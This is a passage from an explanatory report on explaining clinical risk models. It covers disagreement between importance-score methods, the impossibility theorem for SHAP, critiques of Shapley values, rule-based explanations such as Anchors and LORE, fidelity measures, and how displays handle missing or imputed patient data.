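| 1 | Lactate raises risk | Lactate lowers risk |
| 2 | Breathing raises risk | Pulse raises risk |
| 3 | Age raises risk | Breathing raises risk |

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
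| Feature agreement | Features on both lists | 2 of 3 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 1 of 3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same direction | 1 of 3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same position and direction | 0 of 3 |

The other two measures compare how the two methods order any features the user chooses. Rank correlation measures how similar the two orders are overall, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order. If the user chooses only lactate and breathing, methods A and B agree perfectly because both rank lactate higher, even though they disagree about whether lactate is a good or bad sign.

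One study compared six explanation methods on four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features and a reoffending risk score for each. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked near the top by one method tended to be ranked near the bottom by the other. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or worse than disagreement for logistic regression.

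The methods probably disagree partly because they measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the case, measure what a small change would do, while integrated gradients accounts for the whole distance from a baseline. The plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Too little computing cannot explain all of the disagreement, because with only seven features the software could run all 128 combinations for Kernel SHAP.

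In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 data scientists and researchers pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a disagreement, they often chose a method for its theory or how recently it was published (33%), or because its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Choosing by intuition is particularly bad for clinicians who use explanations to check their own judgment, because an explanation chosen for agreeing with them can't serve as a check.

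A clinician will often see only one explanation, and so won't see that another method disagrees. None of the four datasets was clinical, so the study doesn't show how often two methods would disagree about a hospital patient. But the suggested causes of disagreement, such as many features and complex models, are common in hospital systems.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. Clinicians would then see fewer contradictory charts, but those charts could still be wrong, because two methods can agree and both be misleading.

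### What the impossibility theorem proves

A clinician who sees a large positive score for lactate may assume that a slightly higher lactate would raise the predicted risk. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this cannot be concluded from the score alone. Their proof uses two properties that SHAP and integrated gradients share. The scores must add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its baseline prediction, and if a model adds up separate effects, each feature must get the score it would have had by itself.

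Three invented models that use only lactate show the problem. The patient's lactate is 4 and the reference value is 1. Because lactate is the only feature, its importance score must equal the whole difference in predicted risk between those two values.

| Model | Risk at 1 | Risk at 3 | Risk at 4 | Risk at 5 | Lactate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% | 30% | 35% | +20 |
| B | 10% | 35% | 30% | 25% | +20 |
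| C | 30% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 0 |

Models A and B give lactate the same score, but near this patient the risk rises with lactate in A and falls in B. A and C behave identically for lactate values between 3 and 5, but their scores differ because their outputs differ at the reference. The score can therefore mislead a clinician who wants to know how the model behaves near this patient, because it depends on how the model behaves far from the patient.

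The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any behaviour near the patient and any score, some model has both. So no test based only on the score is guaranteed to do better than random guessing at telling whether the output rises or falls with the feature, or whether it responds to the feature at all.

This is a worst-case result. It means that nobody can rely on the score without knowing more about the model, which is a weaker claim than that every score is a guess. The theorem also assumes a flexible type of model, such as a reasonably large neural network. It does not apply to linear models. As stated, it also does not cover decision trees, whose outputs change in steps, although a tree could easily reproduce the table above.

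Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, probably because they depend only on how the model behaves near the input being explained. The tabular datasets covered wine, credit, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone (a shellfish), so the results provide little evidence about how often SHAP fails on vital signs.

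The misreading occurs in medicine. In a 2021 analysis of cancer trials cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, Ruishan Liu, Shemra Rizzo and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's survival result. A zero score is not enough to support this conclusion, although the theorem doesn't show that the conclusion was wrong.

The remedy is to run the model on changed inputs. To find out how a lactate of 5 would affect the prediction, the software can set the value to 5 and run the model once. Broader questions take more runs. In a ten-feature example from Bilodeau and colleagues, checking for sensitivity to small changes takes roughly 20,000 runs, which is a lot for a slow model but may be manageable for a fast one.

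### Features that get credit without affecting the result

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, criticize Shapley values on different grounds. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other features are. For the toy patient's alert, the only such set is fast breathing plus high lactate, so oxygen is irrelevant.

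They then show that an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. The simplest example comes from a follow-up by Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. Converted to percentages, it is a model with two signs, A and B, in which all four combinations are equally common:

| Sign A | Sign B | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 50% |
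| Yes | No | 40% |
| Yes | Yes | 40% |

The patient has signs A and B. When A is present, the risk is 40% with or without B. Yet A's Shapley value is 0 and B's is 5.

A scores zero because its two effects cancel out. The average risk over all four rows is 35%. Knowing that A is present raises it to 40%, a gain of 5 points. If B is already known to be present, the average is 45%, and knowing that A is also present lowers it to 40%, a loss of 5 points. B adds 10 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it averages 5.

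Misleading importance scores are easy to construct. *The Explanation Game* (2025) describes how to choose a decision tree's outputs so that the influential features score zero. To find out how common misleading scores are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked every possible yes-or-no model with four yes-or-no features, except the two that always give the same answer. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input in 62% of the models, and had the largest score of all in 1.9%.

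These percentages count a model as faulty if it fails on even one of its 16 inputs. Out of about a million combinations of model and input, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in about 10% and ranked first in about 0.16%. The count also treats every possible model as equally likely, so we can infer little from it about models trained on patient data.

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explanation. That conclusion is too strong for many clinical uses. They also count it as a fault when an irrelevant feature gets any score, and this happens for some input in almost every model they checked. By that standard, oxygen's 5 points would be a mistake in a chart explaining the alert, but they are correct in one explaining the risk, which rises from 45% to 50%. Clinicians may need both facts, and a chart misleads them when it isn't clear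 which one it shows.

Létoffé and colleagues take a milder view and blame the quantity that the software divides among the features, not Shapley's rule for dividing it. They replace the average output with a measure of whether the known features guarantee the result. For the toy patient's alert, breathing and lactate would each get half the credit, and oxygen would get none. A feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant, but these scores can be much harder to compute.

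A version that needs less computation replaces the model's output with yes or no, depending on whether it matches the model's output for the patient. On six small decision trees from the earlier counterexamples, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one between 4 and 15 times per tree, and the modified version never did. This is a narrow test because the trees were chosen for SHAP's failures on them, and Létoffé and colleagues say the modified version has no general guarantee.

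### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) made the best-known case against relying on these explanations in medicine, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current methods cannot assure a clinician that the prediction for a particular patient is right. They recommend testing models thoroughly instead, both where they were built and at other hospitals, and warn against requiring explanations.

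Part of their argument is that readers fill in what an explanation leaves out. A heat map on a chest X-ray can show that a model relied on one area of the lung, but not which feature of that area it used. Doctors may assume it used the feature they would have looked for. Importance scores leave a similar gap. A long bar for lactate shows that lactate strongly influenced the prediction, but not why. A doctor who knows why high lactate is dangerous can easily assume that the model has learned the same reason, when it may have learned only that doctors order the test for patients they are worried about.

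The later findings on disagreement and the impossibility theorem mostly strengthen this argument. So does *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), a study of 24 intensive care clinicians in which explanations raised confidence but had no apparent effect on how often clinicians agreed with the system.

Others think the answer depends more on the setting. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann and colleagues (2022) applied the arguments to a system that detects cardiac arrest during emergency calls. They concluded that the value of an explanation depends on factors such as how well developers have validated the system, who uses it and what part it plays in the decision. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as one signal to use alongside validation and debugging, without taking a position on how much they are worth.

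Even under Ghassemi and colleagues' proposal, validation measures how a model performs across many patients, so it cannot reveal that someone has entered this patient's lactate as 40 instead of 4.0. A chart that lists lactate first, with its value, might lead a doctor to notice the error, but the doctor would still have no assurance that the prediction is right once someone corrects the number.

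## How do rule-based explanations work?

Three systems could show a clinician the same rule, "if breathing is fast and lactate is high, then alert," and it could mean something different on each.

| Where the rule comes from | What it means |
|---|---|
| The rule is part of the model | The software alerted because it applied this rule |
| Software fitted a simple decision tree to the model's outputs for similar patients | The simple tree alerts because of these two signs, and the model probably does too |
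| Software searched for a sufficient condition (the Anchors method) | While both signs are present, changing the patient's other data is unlikely to stop the alert |

Only the rule in the top row is certain to describe the model correctly. Clinicians will probably assume that every rule does, because "if ... then" normally describes what a program does, so the screen needs to show where each rule came from.

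### Rules that are the model

A rule list is a set of if-then rules in a fixed order. The software checks them from the top and stops at the first one that fits the patient. This list produces the toy model's alerts:

1. If breathing is normal, do not alert.
2. Otherwise, if lactate is normal, do not alert.
3. Otherwise, alert.

The order matters because the last line on its own would alert for everybody. A small decision tree can hold the same logic, with each path from the top of the tree to a leaf forming one rule. *Decision trees* points out that developers can make a tree easier to explain by limiting its depth.

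A scoring table adds up points and converts the total into a risk. A table with 2 points for fast breathing, 2 for high lactate and 1 for oxygen treatment matches the toy model exactly.

| Points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 45% | 50% |

The system alerts at 4 points. The table gives the correct risk for all eight combinations of signs, and the interaction between signs appears as the jump in risk from 3 to 4 points. A nurse could work out the score on paper. A black-box model with dozens of features can rarely be converted into a scoring table this well, so a developer who wants one usually has to train it from the start.

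### Trees fitted around one patient

If the model is a black box, software can fit a decision tree that imitates its outputs. A tree that imitated the model for every patient could be very large, so some methods fit a smaller one that only has to match the model for patients similar to the one on the screen. LIME does the same with a linear model. The advantage of a tree is that it can represent an interaction such as the one between breathing and lactate.

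Parimbelli, Buonocore and colleagues (2023), in *Why did AI get this one wrong?*, introduced a method of this kind for medicine, called AraucanaXAI. It works in five steps:

1. Find the training patients most similar to this one.
2. Create artificial patients who resemble them.
3. Run the black box on the whole group.
4. Fit a decision tree to the black box's outputs.
5. Follow this patient's path down the tree and print it as a rule.

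The developer chooses how many neighbouring patients to use and how deep the tree can grow. The worked example in *araucana-xai*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the software's documentation, uses the 150 closest patients and a maximum depth of three, so no rule can have more than three conditions.

The tree can disagree with the model even about the patient whose prediction it is meant to explain. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) used AraucanaXAI with a model that predicted whether Covid-19 patients in Pavia needed hospital care. The tree matched the model's output for 48 of 50 patients. For the other two, it led to the opposite recommendation, so its rule could not explain the model's. Software can easily detect this mismatch and withhold the rule.

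LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations) builds its tree without any training patients. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, create the neighbours with a genetic algorithm that starts from identical copies of the case. In each of ten rounds, the algorithm swaps values between copies, changes other values at random and keeps the most useful copies. Half of the search is for close copies with the same output as the original, and the other half is for close copies with a different output. Many copies therefore lie near the point where the model's output changes, which is where the tree needs the most detail.

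LORE also produces counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would reverse the output. It finds every path in the tree that ends in a different output and keeps those that need the fewest changes. For the toy patient, these would be "if breathing were normal, no alert" and "if lactate were normal, no alert".

These counterfactual rules are much less reliable than the main rule. Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on data about income, credit and reoffending. The tree matched the black box for the original person in about 96% of cases, but when the researchers changed the person's data as a counterfactual rule suggested, the two agreed in only 59%. In roughly four cases out of ten, the suggested change did not reverse the black box's output. LORE still did better on this test than the four simpler ways of choosing neighbours that the researchers tried.

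### How Anchors finds a sufficient condition

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, took a different approach from fitting a copy of the model. Their method looks for a few facts about the patient that are enough, nearly always, to fix the output. It judges a rule by two numbers:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

- A is the rule's set of conditions, and f is the model.
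- x is the patient, and z is a randomly generated patient.
- Precision is the share of patients meeting the conditions who get the same output as x.
- Coverage is the share of all patients who meet the conditions.

The search goes as follows:

1. Turn the patient's data into conditions such as "breathing rate above 20". The software sorts continuous measurements into bands beforehand.
2. Start with an empty rule, which applies to everyone.
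3. Make longer candidate rules by adding one unused condition at a time.
4. Estimate each candidate's precision. The software keeps the values that the rule fixes, takes the rest from another record, runs the model and counts how often the output stays the same.
5. Set aside any candidate that reaches the required precision, normally 95%.
6. Keep the ten most precise candidates and return to step 3, dropping any rule with lower coverage than the best one set aside. Adding conditions can never increase coverage.
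7. When no candidates remain, return the rule with the highest coverage among those set aside.

Step 4 takes most of the time because every estimate needs many runs of the model. To save runs, the software focuses on the candidate with the best estimate so far and the other candidate that could most plausibly overtake it. It stops once the estimates show with confidence that the other candidate is at most slightly better. Ribeiro and colleagues report times from a few seconds to a few minutes per explanation, which could be slow for a busy ward.

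Suppose that 20% of patients breathe fast, 30% have high lactate and 50% are on oxygen, all independently. For the toy patient, who has all three signs and an alert, the possible rules are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | 6% | 100% |
| Oxygen treatment | 6% | 50% |
| High lactate | 20% | 30% |
| Fast breathing | 30% | 20% |
| High lactate and oxygen treatment | 20% | 15% |
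| Fast breathing and oxygen treatment | 30% | 10% |
| Fast breathing and high lactate | 100% | 6% |
| All three signs | 100% | 3% |

The rule "fast breathing" has a precision of 30% because only 30% of fast-breathing patients also have the high lactate needed for an alert. Two rules reach 95% precision, and Anchors returns "fast breathing and high lactate" because it covers twice as many patients as the other. *MAnchors* (2025), which describes a faster version of the method, calls this process a gradual move from a general explanation to a specific one.

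### What an anchor leaves out

An anchor is sufficient for the prediction but may not be necessary. For a patient with no signs, "breathing is normal" guarantees that there is no alert, and so does "lactate is normal". Anchors returns the breathing rule because it has higher coverage (80% versus 70%). A clinician could wrongly conclude that lactate played no part.

The software may not compare coverage. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), a study of Anchors on text, the default implementation looks for the shortest rule because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation. The two rules here have one condition each, so length would not determine which one the clinician sees.

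High precision can also be almost meaningless when alerts are rare. In the toy model, oxygen has no effect on alerts, and 94% of all patients get no alert. The rule "if the patient is on oxygen, then no alert" therefore has a precision of 94%. If the model alerted for only 4% of patients, this rule would pass the 95% test.

Like Shapley values, precision depends on the comparison patients. In an intensive care unit where 96% of patients had high lactate, "fast breathing" alone would count as an anchor for the toy patient.

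Brown and colleagues applied Anchors to their 55-feature deterioration model. One rule had four conditions: lactate above 1.4 at 20.4 hours after admission and, at 25.8 hours, delivered oxygen above 21%, breathing rate above 20 and heart rate above 92. While all four hold, changes to other measurements are unlikely to take the patient out of the top 5% of risk. Air is about 21% oxygen, so the oxygen condition means the patient was getting extra oxygen. The rule doesn't imply that a heart rate of 91 would end the alert, though readers could easily take it that way.

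People can use these rules to predict what a model will do. Ribeiro and colleagues asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's outputs for new cases, or to answer "I don't know". For a model that predicted income, the students' answers were 55% correct with no explanation, 68% after one LIME explanation and 100% after one anchor. But they answered only 43% of cases with the anchor, compared with 89% with LIME. They mostly recognised when the anchor's rule did not apply.

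The advantage varied with the dataset and the number of explanations. After two explanations, accuracy on the income data was 87% with anchors and 90% with LIME. On data about reoffending, the two methods were equally good after one explanation, but after two, accuracy was 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME. The students were predicting the model's behaviour, which is a different task from deciding whether the model is right about a patient.

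### Fidelity and its trap

Fidelity is how often an explanation's simplified model, such as a decision tree, gives the same output as the original model. *Explainability in action*, a study of healthcare models, calls this decision fidelity and also defines score fidelity, which is 1 minus the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities. A tree can score high on one measure and low on the other. If the original model predicts a risk of 31% and the tree predicts 29%, score fidelity is 98%, but only the original model's prediction reaches the 30% needed for an alert.

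Even decision fidelity can make a bad rule look good. Here is how four simplified models compare with the toy model, using the same patients as before:

| Simplified model | Agrees with the toy model | Share of its alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alert if lactate is high | 76% | 80% |
| Alert if breathing is fast | 86% | 70% |
| Never alert | 94% | It gives none |
| Alert if both signs are present | 100% | 0% |

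In a group of 100 patients, the toy model alerts for 6, all of whom have high lactate. The rule "alert if lactate is high" gives 30 alerts, including 24 that the model doesn't give. The rule still agrees with the model for 76% of patients because neither alerts for the 70 with normal lactate. The rule "never alert" would agree for 94% of patients without explaining any of the model's alerts.

Guidotti and colleagues avoid much of this problem by using the F1 score, which combines the share of the rule's alerts that match the model's with the share of the model's alerts that the rule also gives. "Never alert" scores 0 out of 1, and "alert if lactate is high" scores 0.33. LORE's neighbours also help because they are split about evenly between the two outputs, so "never alert" would agree with the model on only about half of them.

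*To trust or not to trust an explanation* warns that a local tree's fidelity depends heavily on how the software samples artificial patients. If these artificial patients are all nearly identical to the real patient, almost any tree will match the model's predictions for them.

Comparing fidelity across types of explanation is even harder. In the Pavia study, SHAP agreed with the model for all 50 patients and AraucanaXAI agreed for 48. SHAP scores add up to the model's output by design, so its perfect result was close to guaranteed and doesn't show that it explained the model's reasoning better.

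### Thresholds and long rules

A rule that explains an alert doesn't show how far the risk is above the threshold, so a clinician deciding how urgently to act also needs the risk figure.

Changing the alert threshold can change the rule even if the model stays the same. Suppose the hospital lowers the toy model's threshold from 30% to 20%, so that any two of the three signs are enough for an alert. "High lactate and oxygen treatment" covers 15% of patients, more than either of the other pairs, so Anchors would now return that rule for the toy patient. The rule no longer includes fast breathing, although fast breathing contributes as much to the patient's risk as before.

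The Alan Turing Institute lists arbitrary thresholds and lost detail among the limitations of Anchors, because the method first divides continuous measurements into bands. The rule from Brown and colleagues uses a lactate cut-off of 1.4 millimoles per litre, probably because one of the software's bands began there. This might puzzle a clinician, since laboratories commonly treat lactate up to about 2 millimoles per litre as normal. In LORE and AraucanaXAI, the cut-offs come from the tree itself, but they depend on which artificial patients the software happened to create.

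Badly placed bands can also make a rule longer. If a model's predicted risk jumps at a lactate of 3 and the software uses a band from 2 to 4, the band contains patients on both sides of the jump. The condition "lactate between 2 and 4" then has low precision, and the search has to add more conditions to raise it.

Rules get longest near the threshold, where small changes to many features could reverse the output. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man with a 57% predicted chance of earning more than $50,000. His anchor needs nine conditions, including his age band, occupation and country. A rule that long applies to hardly anyone else, and the reader learns little from it except that the case is borderline. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be more useful in such cases. Long rules are awkward for clinical use because borderline patients are often the ones for whom a doctor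 would most like an explanation. Brown and colleagues' rules had between two and six conditions, but their five cases came from patients in the top 5% of risk.

An anchor with 95% precision still has exceptions. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) describes a way to look for them in models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The method uses logical reasoning to check a rule against every possible input and repairs the rule if it finds an exception. The repaired rule has no exceptions, but on some datasets it is longer than the original.

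### Different rules for the same patient

LORE and Anchors both rely on random sampling, so running them again can produce a different rule for the same patient and model. Guidotti and colleagues ran each method ten times on the same cases and compared rules by dividing the number of features two rules share by the number that appear in either. The rules "fast breathing and high lactate" and "fast breathing and fast pulse" share one of three features, so they would score one third.

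| Data and black box | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Credit, neural network | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Credit, support vector machine | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Reoffending, neural network | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Reoffending, support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A support vector machine is another model that is hard to read. LORE's developers ran this comparison themselves. The measure also ignores changes in cut-offs, so these figures may understate how much the printed rules vary.

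Two different rules can both be true, as with the two one-condition rules for the patient with no signs. But a nurse who reopens a record and finds a new explanation, with no new data, could reasonably suspect an error. Saving the rule with the prediction would keep the explanation from changing, although the choice of rule would be just as arbitrary.

### Measuring features within a set of rules

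A rule-based model can still be hard to read if it has hundreds of rules. Two papers from 2025 deal with this by calculating feature importance from the rules.

Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, measure a feature's relevance to a rule by deleting the feature from the rule. A rule's covering is the share of patients in its class (here, those with an alert) who meet its conditions, and its error is the share of all other patients who meet them. The feature's relevance is the rise in error after the deletion, multiplied by the covering.

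The toy rule "fast breathing and high lactate" covers every patient with an alert and has no error. Without the breathing condition, it also covers the 24 patients in 100 who have high lactate but not fast breathing. Since 94 patients have no alert, the error rises to 24/94, or 0.26. Without the lactate condition, the error is 14/94, or 0.15.

Sirocchi and Verda then draw the features as a network. The link between features i and j is strong if both are relevant to the same rule:

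link(i, j) = 1 − Π [ 1 − pᵢ × pⱼ × q ]

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the relevance of the two features to a rule, and q is the relevance of the rule, which is its covering × (1 − its error). Π is the product of the bracketed term over all the rules. A feature's importance is the sum of its links, including a link to itself, as a share of the total.

For the toy alert rule, breathing gets 63% of the importance and lactate 37%, although their Shapley values were equal. Breathing scores higher because fast breathing is rarer than high lactate, so it excludes more patients who should not trigger an alert. The score therefore depends on how common each sign is as well as how the rule uses it.

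The links between features are the most useful part, because a bar chart of importance scores doesn't show them. Sirocchi and Verda analysed a diabetes dataset of 768 people with four rule-learning methods. Glucose was the most important feature in all four. Rules from a decision tree and from a neural network also strongly linked glucose with age and with body mass index, so those features mattered mainly in combination with glucose. On 15 datasets, most of them medical, the rule-based scores identified the five most useful features about as well as permutation importance, and their rankings were often more stable. The paper reports no test with clinicians.

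*Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval* (Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of 301 rules that predicts lymphoedema, a swelling of the arm that can follow breast cancer treatment. Several rules can apply to one patient. The software groups related inputs into factors, such as the type of radiotherapy, and is meant to give higher scores to factors that appear in more of the rules that apply to the patient.

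The published formula doesn't always do that. It adapts a measure from document search that gives higher scores to words found in fewer documents, and then reverses the result. If seven rules of equal length and weight apply to a patient, a factor in one of them scores higher than a factor in four.

Umbrico and colleagues asked 30 people, some of them AI experts, to rate three displays for four patient profiles. Participants rated the raw rules as less interpretable and less useful than a chart or a list of the factors. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly from the others'. The study did not test what participants understood from the displays. The chart and list also omit the cut-offs and combinations that distinguish a rule from a feature ranking.

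### Should hospitals use interpretable models instead?

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly could replace it. An explanation that doesn't match perfectly is wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which.

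This is a strong objection to fitted trees, as the two mismatched patients in Pavia illustrate. It is weaker against Anchors, because a sufficient condition can be true of a model without reproducing the whole model. A clinician who reads the rule "fast breathing and high lactate" learns something correct about the toy model, but not how oxygen affects the risk.

She also argued that interpretable models are easier to check and correct. The standard example is the pneumonia models that linked asthma with a lower risk of death. According to Caruana and colleagues, researchers found the problem because one of the models consisted of readable rules, and they could have removed the one about asthma. They were more worried about a neural network trained on similar data, which was more accurate but might have learned other dangerous patterns unnoticed, so they decided not to use it on patients.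 An importance chart that revealed the asthma effect would not have given the developers a rule to delete.

One objection to interpretable models is that they can be less accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in 2018 that interpretable rule models are unsuitable for most work with text and images, and that in other areas some are "just not accurate enough", but they gave no figures for the loss of accuracy. Parimbelli and colleagues also say that developers in medicine often face a trade-off between performance and intelligibility. Rudin disputes that this trade-off is usual for structured data with meaningful features, such as vital signs and blood results.

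A hospital can choose between a scoring table and a black-box model separately for each use. Developers can train both on the same records and compare them on new patients. If they perform about equally well, the hospital seems to gain little from the black box. If the scoring table misses many more deteriorating patients, its readability may not be worth the harm.

Another reply is that rule models can become too long to read. Sirocchi and Verda note that such models often contain hundreds of rules, and the lymphoedema model needed a summary although each of its 301 rules was readable on its own. Rudin's proposal therefore depends on keeping models short. Sirocchi and Verda also limited length when they extracted rules from a neural network for the diabetes data, stopping at 15 to balance readability against fidelity. Limiting length can reduce accuracy, so a fair comparison has to use the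 short version that clinicians would see.

A rule can be readable and still may not show why it holds, as with MYCIN's tetracycline rule. In the toy scoring table, the 1 point for oxygen treatment is as ambiguous as oxygen's bar on an importance chart.

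## What does an available-input display tell the clinician?

Importance scores and rules can describe a model correctly even if its inputs were wrong. If someone enters another patient's lactate in the toy patient's record, the importance scores will still add up and the rule will still match the alert.

An available-input display shows the clinician the model's inputs. When every input is present, the software only has to list what it received. Missing inputs are harder to display, because the model may have run on a number that nobody measured.

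### The parts of the display

The simplest available-input display puts a tick or a cross beside each input. More detailed displays, such as the mock-ups by Jung and colleagues, add the values, the time of each measurement and warnings for old or unusual data.

| Part | What a clinician can catch | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Present or missing | A test that nobody has done | A result that is present but wrong |
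| Value used | A typing error or another patient's result | An error that looks plausible |
| Time recorded | A result from before the patient got worse | A wrong time in the record |
| Warning for unusual values | A lactate of 40 instead of 4.0 | A lactate of 1.4 instead of 4.1 |

Results from the wrong patient are hard for software to detect because each value may be ordinary. A nurse who reads "oxygen treatment: no" beside a patient wearing an oxygen mask will notice the mismatch. This is a good reason to show the values even if the software also checks them.

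A warning for an unusual value can also appear when the value is correct, since very sick patients do have extreme results. The warning may still be useful, because the model probably learned from few patients with such a value and its output for this patient may be less reliable.

A warning for old data needs a separate time limit for each measurement. Lim, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Intelligibility under Uncertain Data Imputation*, point out that HbA1c, a blood test of average blood sugar over recent months, needs repeating only every three months. A lactate result, by contrast, can be out of date within hours. If the display shows the time of each result, clinicians can overrule a badly chosen limit.

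An available-input display doesn't cover information that the model never receives. If a model has 55 inputs, the display can show a tick beside every one even when none of them records the patient's sudden confusion this morning. To warn clinicians about such omissions, the screen would need a separate note listing what the model doesn't use.

### What the software does with a gap

Gaps in hospital records are normal. Lim and colleagues note that they often arise because patients have only the tests they need, not because anyone made a mistake. Some systems withhold the prediction if too much data is missing, but many fill the gaps with estimates, a method called imputation.

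Suppose that nobody has measured the toy patient's lactate today. The patient is breathing fast and receiving oxygen, and yesterday's lactate was high. The software could fill the gap in several ways:

- **Assume a normal value.** For a patient who has never had a blood calcium test, for example, the software could use the average calcium of patients with normal results. A scoring table does much the same if a missing test gets zero points.
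- **Use the average of all patients.** This is simple, but it ignores everything else in the patient's record.
- **Carry the last value forward.** This works well if the measurement changes slowly or staff repeat it often.
- **Estimate the value from the patient's other data.** A common method called MICE (Multiple Imputation by Chained Equations) predicts each missing feature from the others with a regression model, and goes through the features several times. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a system that uses a separate neural network for this, because blood tests rarely cover all 39 of its measurements at once.

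The table below shows the result of each method for the toy patient. As in the earlier example, 20% of all patients have high lactate, but 60% of those with fast breathing do. Lactate can take any value from 0 (normal) to 1 (high). The importance scores use the reference patient with no signs.

| Method | Lactate used | Risk | Alert | Lactate's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume normal | 0 | 20% | No | 0 |
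| Average of all patients | 0.2 | 26% | No | 4 |
| Estimate from fast breathing | 0.6 | 38% | Yes | 12 |
| Carry yesterday's value forward | 1 | 50% | Yes | 20 |

All four rows describe the same patient and model. Whether staff get an alert depends on how a developer chose, perhaps years ago, to fill in missing lactate values.

Some models don't need a filled-in number. A developer can add a yes-or-no feature, "lactate not measured", and let the model learn how a missing result relates to risk. Suppose doctors had tested most of the patients who worried them, so that only 10% of past patients with fast breathing, oxygen and no lactate result had high lactate. If the risk is 20% without high lactate and 50% with it, the average risk for this group would be 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 23%, and the model would learn to predict about that.

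A decision tree can send a patient with a missing value down a default branch. XGBoost, a popular program for building models from many trees, sets the default direction during training. A tree can also use a surrogate split, which replaces the missing feature with another that divides patients in a similar way. For example, low bicarbonate could stand in for high lactate. A third option is to treat "missing" as its own category.

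In these cases the display has no estimated value to show. It could instead print "not measured, treated as normal" or "not measured, bicarbonate used instead". That is practical for one tree, but in a model with 1,000 trees, different trees might send the same patient in different directions.

### When a gap is informative

Doctors tend to test the patients who worry them, so a missing result is a clue to how ill a patient is. Statisticians call this informative missingness.

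In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) examined how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. The data covered all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. They compared the test results with the timing of the tests, meaning the time of day, the day of the week and how often staff ordered them. Timing predicted survival more accurately than the result did for 118 of 174 tests (68%).

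The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* gives a likely reason. Staff usually take blood in the early morning so the results are ready for the ward round, and a test at an odd hour often means somebody was worried. According to the review, researchers first attributed daily swings in critically ill patients' glucose to the body clock, but at least part of the pattern arose because staff tested sicker patients more often.

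Sicker patients also have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with severe, life-threatening disease (class 4 on a standard anaesthetists' scale) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1).

Assuming that a missing value is normal is often sensible on an ordinary ward, where a missing lactate may mean that no doctor saw a reason to order it. In a trauma unit, the result may be missing because the patient arrived only minutes ago. The display marks both cases with the same cross. Distinguishing "not ordered" from "ordered, result pending" would help, and many hospital record systems should already be able to do this.

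A model that learns from missing tests can also lead to circular reasoning. The toy model with the extra feature would predict a lower risk for an untested patient than the 38% it would get by estimating lactate from fast breathing, because past doctors seldom skipped the test in patients who worried them. If the doctor then takes the low risk as a reason not to order a lactate, the doctor is relying on a prediction that is low partly because no lactate was ordered. A hospital can also unintentionally break the pattern the model learned. If it starts measuring lactate in every new patient, a missing result no longer means what it did in the training data.

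### Importance scores for values nobody measured

The toy patient's importance chart is misleading whichever way the software fills in the missing lactate result. If the software assumes a normal value, lactate scores 0 and a reader could easily conclude that the result was reassuring. If it carries yesterday's value forward, lactate scores 20 and ties with breathing for first place, although nobody has measured lactate today.

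An available-input display exposes both problems.

| Input | Display if lactate is assumed normal | Display if lactate is carried forward |
|---|---|---|
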